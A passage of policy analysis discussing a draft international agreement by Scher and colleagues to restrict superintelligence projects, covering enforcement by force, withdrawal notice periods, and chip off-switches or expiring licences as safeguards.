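Scher and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their draft allows members to take "Protective Actions", ranging from cyberattacks to military strikes, against a project that credible evidence links to superintelligence. Except in emergencies, members must try sanctions and other measures first. An attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or try to change the government. The target and its allies promise not to retaliate.

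The public explanation and the limits on targets improve on an unspoken threat. The promise not to retaliate is hard to believe, especially from a nuclear power whose data centres have been attacked. The draft also lets a member act before the council reviews its action, and a council member that had ordered the attack could apparently veto any criticism. An agreement would be safer if it allowed force only after inspectors had confirmed a violation or the suspect had refused to let them in. Governments would still have their right to self-defence under international law, and none would give it up.

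### Leaving the agreement

A state that plans to race to build AGI may withdraw from the agreement. Most arms treaties let members leave after a few months' notice, and sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice. During that time, the departing state would have to remove its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment from its territory, or make them permanently unusable. It would still be subject to Protective Actions after leaving.

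A small country might comply with a requirement to ship its AI chips abroad after leaving the treaty, but it is hard to imagine the United States doing so, and nobody could force it to. For the two leading states, the year-long notice period would mainly serve as a warning. It would be worth having if inspections continued throughout, because the other members could prepare while knowing that the race had not yet started.

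Stronger guarantees would have to be in place before any country wanted to leave. Scher and colleagues mention off-switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, and new chips that would stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. Countries could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them. These measures would all discourage leaving, but they would also give a rival a weapon. A Chinese official with an off-switch could threaten American hospitals and banks that run on the same chips, and an American official could do the same to China.

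Governments could begin with chips they use only for training, so a hostile shutdown would delay research without cutting off essential services. Licences that expire after a month would be less dangerous than a switch that instantly destroys a chip, because the operator would have time to object. The agency could hold one of the keys needed to renew the licences, so neither rival could shut down the other's chips on its own.
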